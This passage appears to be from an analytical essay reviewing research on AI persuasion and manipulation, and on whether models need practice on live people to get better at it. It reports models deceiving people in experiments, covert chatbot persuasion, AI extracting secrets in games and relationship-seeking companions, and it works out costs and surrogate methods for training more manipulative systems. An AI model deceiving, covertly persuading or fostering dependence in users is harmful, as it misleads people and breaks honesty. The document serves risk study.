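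This is the best evidence that models can manipulate people without having practised on them. People also seem bad at noticing manipulation. In the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the other person felt lied to.

But the task was fairly easy, because everyone in Costello and colleagues' experiments started out unsure. There was also no control group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked about something else. The new beliefs were easy to undo. After another conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. The three models that complied raised belief a lot, but they didn't clearly make people more willing to post in support of the theory. A fraudster has to keep the victim away from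 corrections and get them to act, and these experiments don't show that a model can do either.

### Skills that may still need practice

Models can learn facts, arguments and false evidence from text. It is less obvious that a model can learn from text how to work out what a particular person wants, keep that person's trust or judge when to pressure them.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game to test whether persuaders can work out what the other side wants. The persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. A fully informed target would choose a different proposal, so the persuader has to reveal only the facts that will help, which depend on what the target values and already knows.

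In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts and answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see the program's values and knowledge, but no better than chance when it had to ask about them. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. When the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, but its lead was clearly larger than chance would explain only when it could see the targets' values and knowledge.

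So o3 could persuade people without the skill the game was meant to test. People respond to confident, well-written arguments, and a persuader can often succeed without knowing much about the person they're persuading. This fits the small benefit from personal information in the Levers study and on ChangeMyView. It also means good results in persuasion experiments are poor evidence that a model can read people. A fraudster who has to find out what a victim fears may need that skill much more than someone arguing about policy. o3 is old by now, and newer models may do better, with or without practice on people.

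In the quiz, Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each later question. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop for human persuaders. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount the AI once they had seen it was unreliable.

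This result doesn't prove Claude is bad at keeping trust, because the experiment made it lie on randomly chosen questions. A real manipulator could be honest nine times and lie when it mattered. But if a model can lose part of its advantage within ten questions, we can't assume that success in one conversation will carry over to a relationship lasting months.

None of these studies tested whether a model can choose the right moment to apply pressure. Gemini's appeals to guilt and fear come closest to a test, and they give no sign that it could.

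### How much human feedback the models had already received

Models that were never trained to persuade may still have been shaped by human feedback. All the commercial models in these experiments had been through post-training, which usually draws on people's ratings. Companies publish too little about this process for outsiders to rule out that some of it rewarded persuasion, even unintentionally. The results therefore show that the models needed no special programme of practice on live people, but not that a model with no human feedback would persuade this well.

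The AIs' instructions also drew on some live feedback. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AIs to concentrate on providing information because the Levers study had found that this worked best, and the fundraising instructions also came from an earlier experiment. If the advice to provide information helped as much here as in the Levers study (about 2.3 points), the AIs would still have beaten the debaters by about 2 points without it. One experiment on people can improve every later model this way, which takes much less effort than having each model practise.

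Beating human experts is also easier than it sounds, because canvassers get so little usable feedback from their work. An AI that outperforms them doesn't need their kind of experience to do so, but it might still gain from thousands of conversations with measured results.

The UK's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, seems to think such data could be useful. It doesn't allow most transcripts from the expert comparison to be shared, partly because they contain personal information and partly because someone could use transcripts labeled with their results to train more persuasive models.

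## Separating quick outcomes from slow ones

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AIs with human experts by asking people for their views as soon as the conversation ended. A developer who wants a belief to last, a user to become dependent or a group to change direction can't measure success that soon. The horizon, the time between an attempt at persuasion and the outcome that shows whether it worked, may be weeks or months. The bottleneck claim is strongest for these slow outcomes, because a developer can pay for more participants but can't shorten the wait.

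### Rounds of learning in a year

Eight-week trials allow about six successive rounds of training a year, and one-day trials allow 365. A developer can run many trials side by side to test more tactics in each round.

We can estimate how far testing more tactics per round makes up for having fewer rounds. Suppose each round keeps the best of several candidate tactics, measurements are perfect, and the next candidates vary around the winner as widely as before. The best of 1,000 candidates is on average 3.24 standard deviations better than the mean, so six slow rounds with 1,000 candidates each gain about 19 standard deviations in a year. The best of 12 is on average 1.63 better, so daily rounds with only 12 candidates gain as much in 12 days. No real skill would keep improving at that rate, but testing more candidates per round is clearly a poor substitute for running more rounds.

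Staggering eight-week trials doesn't help much. A developer could start a new group of users every day and, after the first eight weeks, get results daily. But each result would describe a version that was already eight weeks old, and any version built on that result would take another eight weeks to test. The developer would have 56 separate lines of development, each advancing about six times a year.

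The number of rounds matters less when the developer already knows which strategies to compare. One round with enough people can show which of five strategies produces the most trust after eight weeks. Repeated rounds are useful for finding strategies that nobody has thought of.

A developer who wants to steer groups also gets few outcomes, because each group makes only one decision. Suppose half of all groups would decide the way the AI wants anyway, and a new version raises that to 55%. Detecting the improvement takes about 1,560 groups per version. With 50 members in each group, the two versions need 156,000 people, about twice as many as the Levers study had, even if returning participants are counted each time.

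### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Kalla's field experiment, published in November 2026, is the best evidence on AI influence over weeks. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against each user's existing opinion on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

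Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a two-option question about the policy, stealth persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on the stealth result is about 0.085 standard deviations, or about 0.05 after adjusting for prior attitudes. The true effect could therefore be zero and is unlikely to exceed about a third of the open conversation's effect.

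The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade, but that can't explain much of the gap. In the Levers study, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 faded as much, it would be 0.14, still four times the stealth effect.

A more likely reason is that a chatbot may get few chances to argue if it waits for a topic to come up. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that argue against conspiracy theories, suggests that secrecy matters little. Belief fell by 9.1 points when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them. It fell by 11.6 points when the AI had no instruction to persuade but could offer relevant facts and counterarguments. Neither drop differed detectably from the standard version's. Only an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments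 did much worse. If the same is true of economic policy, the stealth chatbot's users probably changed their minds so little because they heard little about the policy.

This experiment is the closest thing to a long test of manipulation, because the chatbot hid its goal. But the chatbot's arguments may have been sound, so the experiment doesn't show what weeks of lying or emotional pressure would achieve.

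Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The result's implications for the bottleneck claim are less clear. A more socially skilled persuader might have found ways to bring up the policy without seeming to, and a chatbot might learn to do that with practice. Testing this would require training a chatbot on eight-week outcomes.

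### What such a weak signal costs

When we measure effects in standard deviations, the sample-size formula becomes n = 15.68 / δ².

| What the developer wants to detect | Size in standard deviations | People per group, unadjusted | People per group, adjusted for prior attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of one open conversation | 0.36 | 121 | 44 |
| A slow effect three times as large as Kalla's | 0.1 | 1,570 | 560 |
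| Kalla's stealth effect | 0.034 | 13,600 | 4,900 |
| A version 25% more effective than Kalla's stealth chatbot | 0.0085 | 217,000 | 78,000 |

Testing whether the stealth chatbot works at all would take about 13,600 people per group without the adjustment. To improve it, a developer would also need to tell a better version from a worse one, as in the last row. If we guess that each participant costs $50 for eight weeks, that comparison would cost about $22 million for 434,000 people, or $8 million with the adjustment. A large AI company could afford this, or it could use its own customers, since 434,000 people is about one in 2,800 of ChatGPT's weekly users. But the test would take eight weeks and show only which of the two versions works better.

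A signal this weak would be hard for a training algorithm to learn from too. Whether someone had the stealth chatbot or the ordinary one explains about 0.03% of the variation in their final attitudes, compared with about 3% for the open conversation. The algorithm would also have to identify which messages, out of eight weeks' worth, had affected those attitudes.

The problem is worst at the start, before a developer has found a stronger tactic. If a tactic had an effect of 0.1, the number of people needed to detect it would fall to about 1,570 per group. The obvious way to find such a tactic is to run faster experiments first, but this works only if tactics that change quick outcomes also change slow ones.

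### Why AI persuasion looks weak outside experiments

AI is persuasive in experiments, but we don't see large effects on elections and public debate. A lack of skill could explain this, which would support the bottleneck claim. People may also be paying too little attention or resisting messages they didn't ask for, or campaigns may not have tried very hard.

Tadepalli argues that success in studies has not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of it and lost badly. Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

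Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, confirms the spending figure, which is more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle. But Deck attributes 90% of the ads, not 90% of the money, to Republican-affiliated groups. An earlier count, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), found that most of the ads and most of the spending were pro-Republican, so Tadepalli is right that the spending leaned Republican.

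The argument from the polls is weaker. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats led the polls by about 9 points in the final three weeks and were on track to win the national House vote by about 14. Morris thinks turnout explains most of the miss, because pollsters reached the right people but guessed wrong about which of them would vote. We can learn almost nothing from that kind of error about whether ads changed minds. The effect of an ad that worked in September would also have shown up already in October's polls. And if AI ads had gained Republicans half a point, nobody could have seen it in a loss that large.

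These ads are also a poor test of AI skill. The Wesleyan Media Project counts any ad that a campaign generated or enhanced with AI tools, so a human strategist may have chosen the message. Some of the ads were deepfakes, which are a form of manipulation. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Texas Senate race (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*), but his win doesn't show how many votes he lost because of the deepfakes.

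Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try, which supports the explanation that campaigns haven't tried very hard. A second report, *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026), adds that the data AI companies gathered in this cycle will help them target future ads at very specific audiences. Campaigns can test ads on volunteers at any time but must wait two years for the next national election.

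AI text messages are a closer match to the experiments. In the campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is a long time to talk to a campaign. Only two or three of every thousand voters contacted had conversations that long. The chatbot was much worse at getting replies than at keeping the interest of people who replied.

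However, developers can get better at attracting replies without slow feedback. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that AI texting systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Detecting a rise in the reply rate from 1.7% to 2.2% takes about 12,000 texts per version, and most people who reply to a text probably do so within a day or two. If AI persuasion is weak because few people reply, developers can quickly practise getting replies on a large scale, though there may be little to learn.

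Tadepalli's other main evidence comes from covert influence operations, which are closer to manipulation. OpenAI's first report on these operations covered five that had used ChatGPT. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operators were motivated and unscrupulous, so their failure gives Tadepalli's argument some support. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and the first report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker.

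Poor arguments are probably not the main problem. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). Kalla's open conversation also worked well on people from the same pool as the stealth group.

Simon thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI can write an argument for almost nothing, yet it saves only a quarter to a half of the cost, as we would expect if most of the money goes on reaching voters.

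Resistance seems to matter, but not enough to explain the whole gap. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against the person's party reduced persuasion by 28%, and people who saw the warning argued back more. That reduction is much smaller than the one in Kalla's study, where the stealth effect was 91% smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

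Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, comes closer to the view that AI lacks skill. His best guess in October 2026 was that AI persuasion, broadly construed, fell between the median human and the median professional. He gives more weight to his overall impression of real-world effects than to the experiments, with moderate uncertainty. Part of his disagreement with Simon and Tadepalli is about definitions. Linch counts capturing attention and building relationships as persuasive ability, so he considers a chatbot that nobody answers a poor persuader, while for Simon it may be a good persuader that lacks an audience.

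Real-world effects are a fair measure of Linch's broad skill only if people have seriously tried to use it. Linch suspects that experiments understate what models can do. He notes that paid raters put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers, while AI comments in the covert experiment on ChangeMyView ranked at about the 98th. The jump is weak evidence for his suspicion, because that experiment had problems with its human baseline and excluded posts. But if models are more capable than their use so far suggests, we can learn little from the missing effects in the midterms about whether models need more practice.

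### Predicting slow outcomes from quick ones

A developer could avoid most of the waiting with a surrogate, a quick measure that predicts the slow outcome. They would run some trials that record both, fit a model that predicts the eight-week result from early signs, and then train the AI on the predictions.

Even a weak surrogate can be better than waiting for the slow outcome. Let r be the correlation, across tactics, between their effects on the quick measure and on the slow outcome. Under the same assumptions as before, choosing tactics by the quick measure gives r times as much gain per round as choosing them by the slow outcome. A year of daily rounds is therefore equivalent to 365 × r slow rounds, while a developer who waits for the slow outcome gets six. The surrogate gives more gain whenever r is above 6/365, or about 0.016. If r were 0.1, a year of daily rounds would be equivalent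 to about 36 slow ones.

This calculation assumes the correlation holds during training, which is unlikely. As with simulated users, each round favours tactics that raise the quick measure without improving the real outcome, so the developer would occasionally have to run an eight-week trial to correct the surrogate. If the correlation broke down after five daily rounds, the developer would get about 30 useful rounds a year, and the wait would still be a serious limit. Slow feedback would be needed only for occasional checks if the correlation held for hundreds of rounds. Whether the bottleneck claim is true for slow outcomes therefore depends largely on how fast the correlation breaks down, which no experiment described here measured for persuasion.

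Evidence is mixed on whether quick measures predict slow outcomes before anyone trains a model on those measures. At Chai, a reward based on immediate reactions also increased the number of users still active a month later. But in the Levers study, conversation's early advantage over a written message had nearly disappeared after a month.

Follow-up surveys measure lasting effects directly. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports that AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points in one experiment and that the effect persisted for a month. Linch cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, a reduction that remained two months later. Models can therefore change some beliefs for weeks without any known training on lasting outcomes, which counts against the bottleneck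 claim for that kind of persuasion.

It may not extend to manipulation, because a false belief has to survive whatever the person hears next. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the effect of AI conversations promoting conspiracy theories. A manipulator who trained only on immediate belief would not learn which lies survive a correction. The manipulator could stage a correction minutes later and measure how much of the belief remained. This would be a quick surrogate, but a chatbot's correction in an experiment is not the same as one from a worried family member.

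Follow-up surveys also lose participants. Someone who felt manipulated is probably less likely to answer a survey two months later, so a tactic that drives suspicious people away can look more effective than it is. The developer also still has to wait two months for the results.

### Users who stay for months

Slow feedback is less of a problem for a company whose assistant or companion chatbot keeps the same users for months. Its records already show what happened to people months after a given conversation, so it can build a first surrogate without waiting. As with any log, though, those records only cover conversations with the old chatbot.

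The best evidence on this kind of use is a randomised trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, led by Hannah Kirk. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes the trial, in which 3,500 people used AI systems over a month. The researchers varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with users and how much contact users had with it. People increasingly sought the AI's company but enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations improved their mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

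Enjoyment is a poor surrogate for dependence, since the two moved in opposite directions. A developer trying to make users dependent would do better to count return visits, which are also quick to measure. Gausen is concerned with developers who intend no harm, and warns that training on short-term preferences may select features that look beneficial at first but harm users in the long run.

People became most attached to AI that was only moderately relationship-seeking. A developer who assumed that more relationship-seeking always produced more attachment would have missed this. The researchers already knew what they wanted to vary, so they could find this pattern in a single month by testing different levels side by side. Having few rounds of feedback is not much of an obstacle for that kind of slow outcome.

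The trial, as Gausen describes it, shows that people can come to want to return to an AI, but it doesn't show that the AI could then get them to hand over money or cut off a friend. Her evidence on deception comes from much shorter encounters. In social deduction games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive not to share information with an AI, AI systems were better than humans at extracting secrets. That is fairly direct evidence of skill at manipulation, but it concerns a quick outcome, visible by the end of a game.

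Gausen suggests that an AI could use the rapport it has built with someone to persuade them more effectively. Comparing Kalla's experiment with the Levers study gives a rough test of this. In Kalla's experiment, the people who had the open conversation had already spent eight weeks with an unmodified chatbot, and their views shifted by 0.36 standard deviations. Participants in the Levers study had no such history with the experiment's model, and they shifted by 9.4 points, or about 0.38 standard deviations if the standard deviation of their answers was 25 points. The topics and participants were different, but familiarity doesn't seem to have added much. However, the unmodified chatbot wasn't trying to win anyone's trust, and one that spent those eight weeks doing so might have had more influence.
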